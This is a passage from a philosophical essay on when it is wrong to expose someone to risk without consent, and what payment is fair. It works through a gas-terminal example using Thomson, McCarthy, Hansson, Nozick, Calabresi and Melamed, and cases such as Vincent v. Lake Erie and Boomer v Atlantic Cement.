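If D pays B 25 or 60, she expects to end up 5 or 40 better off than if he had left her alone. Unless the terminal explodes, D has harmed her only if exposure is itself a harm that no payment can cancel. It is also doubtful that he exploits her, especially if he pays 60. She may still feel that he has wronged her, and there are four plausible explanations. D may have infringed one of her rights, made a decision that was hers to make, left her with an unfair share of her society's risks and benefits, or made a profit that he is not entitled to keep. Only some of these complaints get weaker as D pays more.

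### A right not to be put at risk

Perhaps B has a right that other people not expose her to danger. Thomson (1990) calls this the Risk Thesis in *The Realm of Rights*, although she has doubts about it. The thesis would explain what is wrong with playing Russian roulette on someone who sleeps through it unhurt. The player infringes the sleeper's right, meaning he does what it forbids, whether or not he has a good enough reason.

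By the same reasoning, D infringes B's right when he runs the terminal, but almost everyone who lives near her infringes it too. People who drive past her house slightly raise her chance of dying, and a neighbour who makes toast could start a fire that kills her. If infringing a right were always wrong, hardly anyone could do anything without acting wrongly. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

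In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) accepts the Risk Thesis and avoids paralysis by denying that rights are absolute. A man who suddenly needs a drug to survive may take a little from a neighbour who has plenty and is away on holiday, but he has to compensate her afterwards because the drug was still hers. Drawing on Thomson's work, McCarthy concludes that someone may infringe a right if the resulting good sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right-holder. He measures the burden of a risk by its expected harm. An ordinary drive therefore needs very little justification, while speeding might need a reason such as a critically injured passenger. In normal circumstances, nothing would justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation.

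D might pass this test. McCarthy suggests that the good probably has to be much greater than the burden. The terminal is worth 100 to D and costs B 20, and five times as much may be enough. But if D could make the terminal safe for 30, exposing B only saves him 30, which is not much more than 20. McCarthy also thinks that people should normally seek consent before they infringe a right, even when they may go ahead without getting it, unless asking would be unduly onerous. It would not be for a developer with six neighbours.

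D infringes B's right even if he pays her, just as the man with the drug infringes his neighbour's right even if he later replaces the drug with twice as much. But the payment does discharge D's duty to compensate B. According to McCarthy, D can either pay for the risk in advance or guarantee to make good the loss if it happens. For B, 20 in advance is worth the same as a guarantee of 1,000 after an accident. McCarthy prefers guarantees for most risks, partly because nobody then has to work out how likely the accident was. However, a guarantee from a company with only 10 in assets is worth little.

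D has more than compensated B whether he gives her 25 or 60, and her right gives her no claim to the difference. On McCarthy's view, if she still has a complaint, it is that D had too little reason to expose her to the risk, or that he could have asked for her consent and did not.

Critics object that McCarthy avoids paralysis only by making rights very weak. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, points out that someone may make toast only for a small pleasure. If that justifies infringing a neighbour's right against risk, it is hard to see what the right is worth. McCarthy is willing to accept trivial infringements. He suspects that we take risks too lightly, including very small risks to very large numbers of people, and that recognising the right might make us more careful.

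Limiting the right to high risks would exempt the toast, but it gives strange results when a risk is spread over many people. In Smith's version of an example of McCarthy's, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond or a river. Using the pond would give one neighbour a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. Using the river would give each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance, so if the risks are independent, there is about a 64 per cent chance that he harms somebody. If only the first risk counts as high, he infringes a right only by using the pond, even though using the river is far more likely to harm somebody. B can probably ignore this problem, since a 2 per cent chance of disaster is high by any reasonable standard, but it matters more to people who live further from the terminal and face a lower risk.

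A game of Russian roulette could be no more dangerous than making toast if the player picked a revolver at random from an enormous pile in which only one held a bullet. McCarthy suggests that playing this game is still worse than making toast because the player intends to impose the risk. Smith replies with the case of a man whose toaster is broken and who plays only because someone has offered him a slice of toast for doing so. He no more wants to endanger his victim than he would if he were using the toaster, yet he behaves hardly any better than someone who plays in order to endanger people.

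Smith's own solution is to measure risk by how abnormal the harm would be. If the gun went off, nobody would need a special explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. If a neighbour died because someone made toast, we would want to know what had gone wrong with the toaster or the wiring. This separates the two cases well, but it may leave B without a right against D, since an explosion at a gas terminal would also need a special explanation, such as a faulty valve. Smith allows that people might have two rights, one against harms that would be normal results of an act and another against harms that are probable, in which case B could appeal to the second.

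Thomson explains the wrong of Russian roulette without appealing to a right. She imagines a landowner who throws a log into the highway, and asks whether he infringes a claim of everyone who might have tripped over it, including a man who was in Hong Kong at the time but could have changed his plans and flown in. She would rather not say that he does. Her simplest explanation of the wrong in Russian roulette is that the player imposes a high risk and nothing in the circumstances makes this permissible.

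If that is all we can say about D, he may act wrongly without wronging B in particular, and any stranger could make the same complaint as B. This seems to leave something out. Smith observes that a victim of Russian roulette would see the game as a violation of his rights, and that he or a bystander may use force to stop it. People usually may not use force to stop conduct that is merely wrong, such as rudeness.

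### A decision that was B's to make

Suppose B's brother impersonates her and signs a contract under which D pays her 60 to live beside the terminal. He wants nothing for himself and gets her a better deal than she could have got. B could still object that the decision to live with the danger was hers to make. If D then abandons the project before any gas arrives, her brother has still overstepped, though nobody has put her at risk.

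D makes the same decision for her when he pays her without asking. She can object to this equally at +5 and at +40, and paying her 80 would not remove the objection. She might not mind much if she would have accepted 60 at once. But someone who borrows a friend's car without asking did not have permission just because the friend would have given it, even if the friend readily forgives him.

This complaint has its own problem, because people constantly decide things for one another. When the owner of a village's only shop closes it, he decides how far everyone else will have to travel for bread. His customers may be sorry, but he was entitled to make that decision. B could reply that the shopkeeper merely stops doing something for his neighbours, whereas D brings a danger to her home. The distinction is reasonable, but it relies on something like the right not to be put at risk, so B must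 again explain why she has no such complaint about drivers.

It is also unclear how everyone could keep the final say. If a million people live near the terminal and D goes ahead without asking, he decides for all of them. But if he needs permission from each of them, one person who refuses decides for the other 999,999, most of whom might be glad of the money.

McCarthy's distinction between seeking consent and obtaining it offers a partial answer. B may be entitled to a say even where she cannot have a veto. D could publish his safety studies, hold a public vote and offer to rehouse the people who object most strongly. A resident who argued against the terminal and lost the vote has less to complain about than one who first hears of the project when the cheque arrives. The outvoted resident has still not consented, though, and she had no real say if D signed the building contracts before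 the vote.

A related complaint is about D's power over B more than any single decision. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm 2022) connects imposing risks with domination.

### An unfair system of risks

Neither complaint so far gives B any claim to 60 instead of 25. To find one, we may have to look at how her society distributes risks and benefits.

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, Fletcher (1972) argues that everyone has a right to roughly the same degree of security, and that the law of compensation for injuries should reflect this. Two pilots flying in the same area endanger each other about equally, so one owes the other damages for a collision only if he was negligent. But people on the ground do nothing to endanger a pilot, so the risk he imposes on them is what Fletcher calls nonreciprocal. If he crashes into their houses, he owes them compensation even if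 he flew carefully.

Fletcher's approach deals well with most everyday risks. People who drive or keep pets expose each other to similar dangers, and he thinks they have to put up with the ordinary ones. It is less clear how his approach applies to someone who never drives but lives on a busy road.

B is like the people on the ground, so D owes her damages if the terminal explodes. But Fletcher would not necessarily let her stop the project, because he thinks society may often need to distribute risks unequally. He also would not award her damages if nothing happens. He describes compensation as a surrogate for equal security, and if D can pay it in advance, 25 seems to be enough. Reciprocity depends on the dangers people create, not the profits they make, so it gives B no reason to expect 60.

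Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, argues that Fletcher compares the wrong things. He finds no compelling moral reason to care about nonreciprocity as such, and thinks two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. Both seem to favour B if D pays nothing, because D could have bought safety equipment, B could have escaped the risk only by moving house, and D keeps the whole 100. If D pays B 60, the distribution of benefits no longer counts so clearly against him.

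The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson makes benefits part of the test for whether someone may impose a risk. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), he starts from a right not to be exposed to risk through other people's actions and asks what could override it. He rejects requiring only that total benefits outweigh total risks, because one person could then endanger another for his own profit and pay her nothing. But if each risk had to be outweighed by a benefit to the person who bears it, hardly anyone could drive in Stockholm, since most residents gain nothing from a particular stranger's journey.

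Hansson therefore lets people exchange risks. Drivers exchange similar risks, because each puts up with the others' driving and may drive in return. People can also exchange different risks. Suppose one factory pollutes your air to make a product you never use, and a distant factory pollutes someone else's air to make a product you do use. If that person uses the product made near you, you both gain from the arrangement, although you have never met.

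Hansson's last condition is that the system must be equitable. He imagines a society in which the upper class lives in safety while the lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Everyone gains, but the lower class does not get a fair share. He concludes that we may expose someone to a risk only if the risk belongs to a wider system of risk-taking that benefits her and gives her a fair share of the gains.

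If we treat the terminal as the whole system, his conditions give the following results for B.

| Condition | D pays 0 | D pays 25 | D pays 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total benefits outweigh the risk | Met | Met | Met |
| B's own benefits outweigh her risk | Not met | Met | Met |
| B also gets a fair share of the benefits | Not met | Met only if 5 out of 80 is fair | Met if an equal split is fair |

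At +5, B is in much the same position as Hansson's lower class. She gains a little from an arrangement worth far more to somebody else. At +40, she probably has no complaint of this kind, even though D never asked for her consent.

B can complain about her share without having made a deal with D. Hansson speaks of a right not to be "exploited" by people who impose risks, although the neighbours of the two factories in his example never bargain with anybody. D's payment matters because it changes what B gets from living beside the terminal. Cheaper gas or a new road to her village would matter for the same reason, and a road would not be a payment for her consent.

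D could cite Hansson's condition in his defence, since it applies to a whole social system. B heats her house and takes medicines thanks to risks that other people bear. If she gains far more than she loses overall, D might say that the system already works to her advantage and that he owes her nothing. She could answer that a system is not equitable if developers keep all the profit from endangering their neighbours. But if no other developer pays either, her complaint seems to be at least as much about society's rules as about D.

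Hansson calls his criterion preliminary and accepts that he has not made it precise. Even so, it requires D to explain why B in particular should bear the terminal's risks, not just argue that the terminal is worth them.

Contractualists, including Johann Frick, James Lenman and Rahul Kumar, approach the same question by asking what each person could reasonably reject. On one version that Smith describes, we should choose, roughly, the option that makes the strongest individual complaint as weak as possible. The ex ante form of this view discounts a complaint about a possible harm by the harm's probability, so B's complaint about the danger counts for 20 rather than 1,000.

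To apply this to the terminal, suppose we measure each person's complaint against an option by how much better they would expect to do under the option that is best for them.

| Option | D's complaint | B's complaint | Stronger complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No terminal | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| D pays 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| D pays 25 | 25 | 35 | 35 |
| D pays 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The contractualist test favours a payment of 25 only because we have compared D's paying 60 with his endangering B for nothing, which he may never have been entitled to do. Without that option, the most D could have is 75, so his complaint about paying 60 falls to 35. That equals B's complaint about getting 25, so the test no longer favours either payment. If complaints also count for more when they come from someone who would be worse off, B's complaint is stronger, because she would have only 5 if D paid 25, whereas he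 would still have 40 if he paid 60. We therefore cannot use the test to work out what B is owed until we decide which options D was free to choose.

Other contractualists judge complaints ex post, by how things turn out. If the terminal explodes, B ends at −975 if she was paid 25 and at −940 if she was paid 60. She could reasonably object to either, whatever her chances were beforehand. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends this approach as viable but acknowledges that it seems to prohibit a range of valuable activities. For example, somebody is certain to die on the roads, and that person's complaint looks stronger than any driver's complaint about having no roads.

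Endörfer, writing in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, suggests that compensation is likely to be very important to a compromise. Society could allow highly beneficial activities to continue but require compensation for the harm they cause. B would then be guaranteed 1,000 if the terminal explodes, which protects her much better than 60 in advance. This works as long as money can replace what she loses. If the explosion kills her, there is nobody to compensate, except perhaps her family.

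### Profiting from someone else's right

The last complaint is about D's profit itself. Suppose D's builders park on B's empty field while she is abroad and leave it as they found it, saving him 30 in parking fees. B has lost nothing, but she could fairly ask for some of the 30, because the field was hers. Lawyers discuss gains like this under unjust enrichment. If B has a right not to be put in danger, D seems to do something similar when he saves 30 on safety equipment by endangering her.

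Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, identifies this idea as central to Fletcher's theory. Hurd and Fletcher both discuss *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, a 1910 case in which a crew kept their ship tied to a dock through a two-day storm. This was reasonable, but the ship did $500 of damage to the dock, and the court made the ship's owner pay for it. The owner had benefited from the act that caused the damage.

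An airline, by contrast, gains nothing when its plane crashes into a house, and D would gain nothing from an explosion. Hurd argues that any unjust gain in these cases must come earlier, while the airline or D is imposing the risk. The owner of an ocelot, a kind of wild cat, gains unfairly from the day he brings it home, and stops gaining when it gets out and mauls a child. It follows that people should pay for the nonreciprocal risks they impose even if no harm results, or, as Hurd puts it, be "taxed for risks, not sued for harms". She means this as a criticism of Fletcher, because tort law requires a harm before anyone pays damages. But B might welcome the conclusion, since it would give her a claim against D even if nothing exploded.

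The size of her claim depends on how much D gained by infringing her right. If he could have made the terminal safe for 30, he gained 30 by not doing so. He keeps 5 if he pays her 25, but paying her 60 costs him twice what he saved. If he had no safe way to run the terminal, the whole 100 comes from exposing her to the risk, and he keeps 40 after paying her 60.

It is far from obvious that D should have to give all of this up. In *Vincent*, the shipowner paid for the damage to the dock, not for the value of the ship it had saved. McCarthy's man with the drug saved his own life by infringing his neighbour's right, but he owes her only for the drug. If D's case were like these, he would owe B 20 and could keep the rest.

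B can point out that the crew and the sick man were in an emergency and had good reason to act as they did. D was in no emergency and could have asked her. Her claim to his profit is therefore much stronger if he had no adequate justification for exposing her to the risk. If he was justified, she may have a claim to compensation but not to the profit.

Even if D's gain is unjustified, it does not follow that B should receive it. A fine would also take the 30 from D, and giving it to B would leave her better off than if he had respected her right. B can reply that she has a better claim to the money than D does, because he used something that was hers to grant or refuse. It is harder to say whether she also has a better claim than the public, especially when a million other residents could make the same argument about the same 30.

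### What is left if D gains nothing?

The hobbyist's case shows how these complaints relate to exploitation. His experiments earn him nothing but give B the same expected loss of 20. Suppose he pays her 25 out of his savings. He still exposes her to danger and still decides for her, so her first two complaints do not depend on his making a profit. She cannot ask him to hand over a wrongful gain, because he has not made one. Her complaint about an unfair system applies only in part, because he still endangers her more than she endangers him but makes no profit that she could claim a fair share of.

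When B says that D is getting rich by endangering her and should give her some of the money, she may therefore be complaining that the benefits are unfairly distributed or that D's gain is wrongful. These are the complaints that overlap with exploitation, which also concerns fairness and what the wrongdoer gains.

Neither unjust enrichment nor an unfair system of risks is quite the same as exploitation, though. Ferguson thinks that exploiters believe, or ought to believe, that their gains wrong the other person. Hurd thinks unjust enrichment has no such condition, since someone who takes another person's umbrella by honest mistake still has to return it. Similarly, D might have to give up what he saved on safety even if he had no way of knowing that the terminal was dangerous. An unfair system of risks doesn't require anyone to take advantage of anyone else either. If a hundred developers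 each choose the cheapest site, and most of the sites happen to be in one valley, its residents may bear far more than their share of the risk even though no developer set out to use them.

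## What price is fair when a risk is imposed without permission?

Suppose D accepts that he owes B something for endangering her and asks how much. The lowest figure he could plausibly defend is 20, which covers her expected loss. Robert Nozick gives one of the clearest arguments that 20 is too little, although as a libertarian he might be expected to accept a payment that leaves D free to act and B no worse off.

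### Nozick's two questions

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, describes a person's rights as a boundary that others may cross if she consents. In the chapter "Prohibition, Compensation, and Risk", he asks why we should forbid any crossing if the victim is compensated, and why we should ever allow one to which the victim did not agree beforehand. If we allowed every compensated crossing, D could go ahead by paying 20. Forbidding every crossing without prior consent would stop D whatever he paid, and would also mean punishing people for accidents.

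Nozick assumes at first that victims can easily collect what others owe them. Without that assumption, compensation alone is clearly not enough. A thief who is caught one time in ten, and pays only for what he took that time, still profits from stealing, so we need penalties as well. It is harder to say whether anything is wrong with a boundary crossing when the victim is certain to be compensated.

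Full compensation, in Nozick's sense, leaves the victim as well off, by her own ranking of outcomes, as she would have been if the other person had not crossed her boundary. A payment of 20 fully compensates B.

### Who gets the surplus?

Under the heading "Dividing the Benefits of Exchange", Nozick imagines a buyer who would pay up to $n for permission to do something to a seller, and a seller who would accept as little as $m. For D and B, n is 100 and m is 20. Nozick points out that letting people cross boundaries for full compensation has the same result as making every seller accept $m. D would keep the whole surplus of $80, although B might have got some of it by bargaining. Nozick says such a rule divides the gains in "an unfair and arbitrary manner".

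B's complaint is about unfair shares in a deal that never took place. She has no net loss by her own valuation, but she objects that, of all the prices she and D might have agreed on, D picked the one that suited him best. A worker who gets exactly her reservation price could make a similar complaint, but Ferguson would say that she cancelled it by consenting to the job, whereas B never consented. The argument also gives a reason to count B as a party to D's project and not just as an outsider who might get hurt, because if D needed her permission, she had something to sell.

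Nozick thinks nobody has an acceptable theory of the fair price, but he doesn't need one to make this point. He assumes only that there is no good reason for the buyer to get all the gain every time, so his argument does not show that 60 is fair or that 25 is unfair.

D might reply that he isn't buying anything from B. He runs a terminal, and the danger to her is a side effect. Nozick considers a rule that would support this reply, under which people who use something as a resource would pay the market price, and people who damage it as a side effect would pay only full compensation. He rejects it because places to dump side effects are themselves resources that people buy and sell. A factory owner who lets waste run into a neighbour's pond would otherwise have to rent a pond. D gains nothing from B's presence, but he needs land around the terminal to take the damage from an explosion. A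 more scrupulous developer might buy that land and leave it empty. D uses B's land as a safety zone without renting it. This is a better reason to say that he gains from something of hers than any the disappearance test provided.

That test suggests another reply, which Nozick's own view of blackmail seems to support. A blackmailer's victim pays for silence but would be just as well off if the blackmailer did not exist. Nozick calls such an exchange unproductive and argues that the seller may charge only for what he gives up. For instance, a writer who discovers a secret may charge for the royalties he would lose by leaving it out of his book, but no more. D would also be just as well off if B did not exist. If B's permission is like the blackmailer's silence, she may charge only the 20 that it costs her to give it.

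But Nozick does not treat every case of this kind as blackmail. Suppose your neighbour plans to put up a hideous structure on his own land. You would be better off if he didn't exist, yet Nozick thinks paying him to drop the plan is a productive exchange, as long as he really wanted the structure and did not invent the plan just to be paid for dropping it. B really wants to be safe, so she seems free to bargain for a share of the surplus. Someone who bought a house beside the site only to charge D for her signature would be more like the blackmailer.

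### What would B have got by bargaining?

Nozick's "market compensation" is the price the two sides would have agreed on if they had negotiated beforehand. It is usually higher than full compensation. How much higher depends on what D could have done instead of dealing with B.

| D's best alternative to B's permission | The most D would pay B |
|---|---|
| None, because there is no other site and no way to make this one safe | 100 |
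| Spend 30 on safety equipment | 30 |
| Build at an equally good harbour, whose residents would accept 22 | 22 |

In the third case, 21 would be a good result for B, so she could hardly accuse D of cheating her by paying 25. In the first case, a patient negotiator might get 60 or even 90. We cannot say that 25 is too little until we know which case D was in.

A hypothetical bargain also carries over any unfairness in the real world. If the people at the other harbour would accept 22 only because they are desperate for money, their poverty lowers B's price as well. Full compensation has a similar defect because it depends on the victim's own valuation, and a poor resident may ask less than a rich one for bearing the same danger. A developer who fully compensates everyone will therefore find it cheapest to endanger the poor.

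Nozick thinks the best way to find out what two people would have agreed is to let them negotiate, and he calls any other way of calculating market compensation inaccurate and cumbersome. He also notes that the amount needed for full compensation may change. Someone who knows that others want her property may come to value it at its market price, and would then feel worse off with anything less. If B learns that D would have paid 60, she may no longer regard 20 as full compensation.

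### Fear and the cost of asking

Nozick finds the objection about shares less interesting than the objection that some compensated crossings cause fear. A man hears that someone broke an arm in a fall and collected $2,000, and he thinks the money well worth the injury. Then a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm in the next month", and promises him $2,000 if he does. The man will spend the month afraid. An extra $500 would not calm him, because he fears the broken arm itself, even if he would accept the injury and the money together. If the law allowed such attacks, people who were never attacked would also be afraid, and no particular attacker would owe them anything for that fear. Nozick concludes that we have reason to forbid assaults and not merely to put a price on them. By contrast, he would not spend a month in fear if he heard that somebody might take his car and compensate him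 fully.

This gives B's neighbours a complaint if they dread gas terminals in general. It does not help someone who has never heard of D's terminal, and Nozick allows that a small risk may frighten nobody, even if many such risks together would. He also admits that his explanation would not be very deep if people could get used to the attacks. His admission seems right for terminals too. Residents who had lived beside them for generations might no longer fear them, but that would not give D a better right to build another.

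Nozick's main reason for ever allowing a crossing without consent is that asking may be impossible or very expensive. The person affected may be spending six months in a monastery under a vow of silence, or nobody may know who the victim will be. Requiring prior agreement in such cases would rule out acts whose benefits are large enough to compensate for the harm. But Nozick does not think people may go ahead whenever asking would cost more than compensating, because the objections about fear and the division of benefits still apply. He therefore requires the benefits to be "great enough", and concedes that he has no precise test of when they are.

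Even if D has a million neighbours, the cost of asking them excuses only his failure to ask. He can still pay each of them 60. If he pays 20, he needs some other reason for keeping the other 40.

Nozick himself seems to forget this when he discusses pollution. He thinks airlines, airports and ultimately passengers should fully compensate nearby homeowners for plane noise, by soundproofing their houses and making up any remaining loss in value. He does not suggest also giving homeowners part of what the flights are worth to passengers, although flying over their houses is as much a crossing without consent as the chapter's other examples. Perhaps he thought a share would be too hard to work out, but that would be a strange reason for setting it at zero.

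In *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, Rabinowitz (1978) objects to the whole approach, arguing that Nozick treats each risky act as an isolated event between someone who creates a risk and someone who bears it, when nearly everyone does both. Rabinowitz would have public rules say who may impose which risks, judge those rules by what happens when people comply with them, and choose the rule-makers by something like a democratic procedure. On this view, B should get whatever good rules award to people in her position, and what she could have extracted from D in a private bargain hardly matters.

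Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, criticises Nozick from the opposite direction. Warren's main target is Nozick's defence of a minimal state, but Warren also argues that Nozick relies, without saying so, on a restricted conception of natural rights instead of an absolute one. If D may cross B's boundary whenever asking is too expensive and the benefits are great enough, B's right can be criticised as very weak, just as McCarthy's version can. Someone who thinks only consent can permit the crossing will say that no price is fair without B's agreement, but then has to solve the problem of paralysis.

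### Property rules and liability rules

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, distinguish three ways the law can protect something a person owns. Under a property rule, anyone who wants it must buy it at a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy it if they pay a price set by a court or another public body. If it is inalienable, the owner may not sell it. The same house can be protected in all three ways. A neighbour who wants it must persuade the owner to sell, the government may take it if it pays compensation, and the owner cannot validly sell it while drunk.

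The law also has to specify whom it protects. Calabresi and Melamed describe four rules for a polluter and his neighbour. If D and B can bargain easily, the rules give these results.

| Rule | D pays B | D ends at | B ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| D needs B's permission | 20 to 100 | 0 to 80 | 0 to 80 |
| D may go ahead if he pays damages | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| D may go ahead and owes nothing | 0 | 100 | −20 |
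| B may stop D if she compensates him | 0 | 100 | −20 |

D builds the terminal under every rule, because its value to him exceeds the loss it causes her. Under the last two rules, B would have to pay him about 100 to stop, and she would rather bear a loss of 20. An economist who cared only about whether the terminal was worth building could therefore be indifferent between the rules, though B would not be. Nozick criticises the second rule for giving D the whole surplus.

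The usual argument for liability rules is that bargaining often fails. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town of 100,000 people who would pay $100 each on average, or $10 million in all, for a park on land that belongs to 1,000 owners. Each owner would sell for $8,000, or $8 million in all, so everyone could gain. But each owner has a reason to overstate the plot's value to get more of the $2 million surplus. If the owners ask for more than $10,000 on average, the town gives up and nobody gains. If the state can value the plots at $8,000 each and force the owners to sell at that price, the park goes ahead.

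The state could just as easily set the owners' price at $9,000 as at $8,000. The higher price would split the surplus equally and still leave no one able to hold out for more. Taking away the owners' power to refuse solves the problem, but it doesn't determine how much they should be paid. Calabresi and Melamed make the related observation that the sums paid after accidents and compulsory purchases have in practice varied with society's views about who should have more. So a court that let D go ahead without the consent of a million people could order him to pay them 60 each.

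Official prices may also be wrong. An owner with a sentimental attachment to a plot might honestly value it at $12,000, and an official cannot easily tell that owner from one who is bluffing. Similarly, D cannot easily tell whether B is unusually cautious or bluffing.

According to Calabresi and Melamed, the law does not simply charge a thief for what he takes because his willingness to pay an official price does not show that the goods are worth more to him than to their owner. The law adds a penalty to stop people from turning property rules into liability rules whenever they like. It treats a careless driver differently because, unlike a thief, who knows what he wants and who owns it, the driver could not have negotiated with the person he was going to hit.

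By this reasoning, a developer with six neighbours is more like the thief, and one with a million is more like the driver. The first should pay more than damages, or others will copy him and stop asking for permission. But this is a reason for society to penalise him, and a fine paid to the government would deter others equally well. The reason to give the money to B has to come from Nozick's point that she had a permission to sell.

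### A dock in a storm

Courts have had to put figures on such acts. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, the case of the ship that stayed tied to a dock during a storm, the dock's owners asked for $1,200 and a jury gave them $500. The Supreme Court of Minnesota upheld the award in 1910, although it found that the crew had shown "good judgment and prudent seamanship". If the storm had thrown a disabled ship against the dock, the ship's owner would have owed nothing. But this crew had deliberately held the ship in place, replacing the ropes as they broke, and saved it at the expense of the dock's owners. The court compared them to a starving man who may take food without guilt but should pay for it when he can.

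One judge dissented, joined by a colleague. He argued that the ship's owner would have owed nothing if the first ropes had held, and that it should make no difference that the crew had to replace them. He also thought that people who build docks and contract with ships accept the risk of storms. Neither argument is much of a defense for D, because B never contracted with D and no storm forced D to build.

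The law does not let dock owners turn a ship away in an emergency, which is a good reason to give them no share of the ship's value. An owner who could name a price during the storm might have charged almost as much as the ship was worth, much as the stranger in the desert could charge $1,000 for water. The Minnesota court cited a Vermont case in which a dock owner had to pay damages because his representative had cast off a ship sheltering there. Someone with no right to refuse has no permission to sell, and so has no claim to the price it would have brought. B's position is different if she was entitled to refuse.

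### A cement plant near Albany

Seven property owners near a cement plant had something like a right to refuse its pollution until the New York Court of Appeals decided *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co* (1970). The plant covered their land in dirt and smoke and shook it. Under the existing rule in New York, a court would order a polluter to stop if the damage was substantial, even if stopping cost the polluter far more than the pollution cost the neighbours. In an earlier case, the court had stopped a mill worth over a million dollars from polluting a farmer's stream because it considered damage of $100 a year substantial.

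The cement company had invested more than $45 million in its plant and employed over 300 people. The trial court put the permanent damage to all seven owners at $185,000, or about 0.4 per cent of that investment. The majority on appeal allowed the company to keep operating if it paid permanent damages, and left the trial court free to reconsider the amount. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, the majority replaced a property rule with a liability rule.

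The majority considered giving the company 18 months to cure the problem before closing the plant, but objected partly because the threat of closure would put pressure on the company to settle. To the neighbours, that pressure was bargaining power, which they could probably have used to get far more than $185,000. The company could answer that the neighbours would then be exploiting its inability to move the plant. A fairer measure might be what the neighbours could have got before the company built the plant, when it was still free to go elsewhere. This would avoid giving either side a windfall. It would also deny the company any credit for having built before negotiating, which seems right, since it knew when it opened in 1962 that people lived there.

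Judge Jasen made that last point in his dissent. He accused the majority of "licensing a continuing wrong" by letting the company harm its neighbours for a fee. The state may take private property for public use if it pays, but he saw no public use in a private company's profits. He also feared that once the company had paid, it would have no incentive to clean up. The majority thought instead that the prospect of paying would encourage the cement industry to find cleaner methods.

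Both predictions could be correct, because a fee gives the payer licence to be careless mainly when it stays the same however careful he is. A company that has not yet paid can reduce its bill by polluting less, but one that has already paid permanent damages saves nothing by improving, at least where those neighbours are concerned. Suppose D's 20 covers one year's risk and an inspection costing 5 would halve the danger. If D pays each year according to that year's risk, the inspection reduces his payment by 10. If he has already paid B a lump sum covering all future years, it saves him nothing.

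Besides his concern about incentives, Jasen thought a private company should not be able to buy the right to harm people who would not sell it. Raising the fee to include a share of the profits would answer Nozick's complaint about the surplus, but not this objection.

### A housing estate in breach of a promise

English courts have sometimes awarded something close to market compensation. In *Wrotham Park Estate v Parkside Homes* (1974), a developer built in breach of a restrictive covenant, a promise attached to land that limits its use. HCR Law's *Morris-Garner and Another (Appellants) –V- One Step (Support) Ltd (Respondent)* (2018) explains that the judge awarded damages to the neighbouring estate's owner instead of ordering the developer to undo the breach. The judge aimed to award what the developer would have paid for a release from the covenant if it had negotiated one before building,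 and set the sum as a share of the developer's profit.

A share of the profit can be less than the victim's expected loss. B's expected loss is 20, a fifth of D's profit of 100, so a court that awarded her a tenth of the profit would leave her worse off than ordinary damages would. A court constructing an imaginary bargain should start with the least B would have accepted, then use D's profit to decide how much to add.

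The UK Supreme Court restricted these awards in 2018, in *Morris-Garner v One Step*. One Step, which supported young people leaving care, sued its founder, Karen Morris-Garner, for breaking promises not to compete with it. It wanted the fee she would have paid to be released from those promises. West (2018), in *Supreme Court curtails negotiating damages*, reports that the court allowed such fees for breach of contract only where the broken obligation protected an asset with economic value. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the court sent the case back for an assessment of One Step's actual financial loss. In the leading judgment, quoted by the law firm Stewarts, Lord Reed described *Wrotham Park* as now of "little more than historical interest".

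Courts can still award a hypothetical fee when someone infringes a property right. If D's builders park on B's field without permission, she can ask for what she would have charged them, even though the field is unharmed. If D exposes her to a 2 per cent chance of death, it is much less clear that he has taken an asset with economic value. Yet D would pay more for permission to endanger her than for permission to park. Courts have good reasons not to treat people's lives as assets, but as a result they may be more willing to make D pay for parking on B's field than for risking her life.

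### Losses that no payment can make good

So far, B's possible loss has been a sum of money. Nozick describes three ways to treat acts that might cross someone's boundary. We can forbid them, allow them if the actor compensates the people he actually harms, or allow them if he compensates everyone he exposes to the risk. When money can replace what people lose, the last two options may be nearly equivalent, because people can convert one kind of payment into the other.

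Suppose each of the 1,000 residents near D's factory has an independent 2 per cent chance of losing 1,000. If D pays each of them 20 in advance, they can put the 20,000 into a common fund, which will have roughly 1,000 for each of the 20 or so who suffer the loss. But if the risk is instead a single explosion at D's terminal that would cost every resident 1,000, the fund can't cover the losses. It will probably never have to pay anything, but if the terminal explodes, it will owe 1,000,000 and hold only 20,000, so each resident will just get back the 20 she put in.

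People can also convert a payment due after an accident into one they receive beforehand. If D has promised B 1,000 in the event of an accident, she can sell that claim to a company now for up to 20, its expected value. Nozick suggests using such sales to deal with deaths. D would owe money to the estate of anyone he killed, and people could sell their estates' claims while still alive to enjoy the proceeds. Nozick admits that this would not fully compensate anyone who actually died.

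No sum could compensate B for her death. She might accept 20 for a 2 per cent chance of death, but it doesn't follow that she would accept fifty times as much for certain death. She would probably refuse any amount. Nozick notes that a rule allowing only compensated harms would in effect forbid harms that nobody can compensate. If we extended that rule to every chance of causing death, it would forbid driving. He therefore proposes paying people for their exposure to risk, as the next best thing. By B's own valuation, a payment of 20 can leave her no worse off ex ante, though it could not do so if she died.

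Even the second-best arrangements fail after a large enough disaster. The explosion may ruin D's company, kill B, and kill the relatives who would have inherited her claim. An insurer might still be able to pay if the damage were confined to one town, but a wider disaster might destroy the insurer too. A promise to pay after such an event is worth nothing now, and no company would buy B's claim, because it could never collect. Any payment for such a risk therefore has to be made in advance, even though McCarthy's preference for guarantees over advance payments seemed sensible for ordinary accidents.

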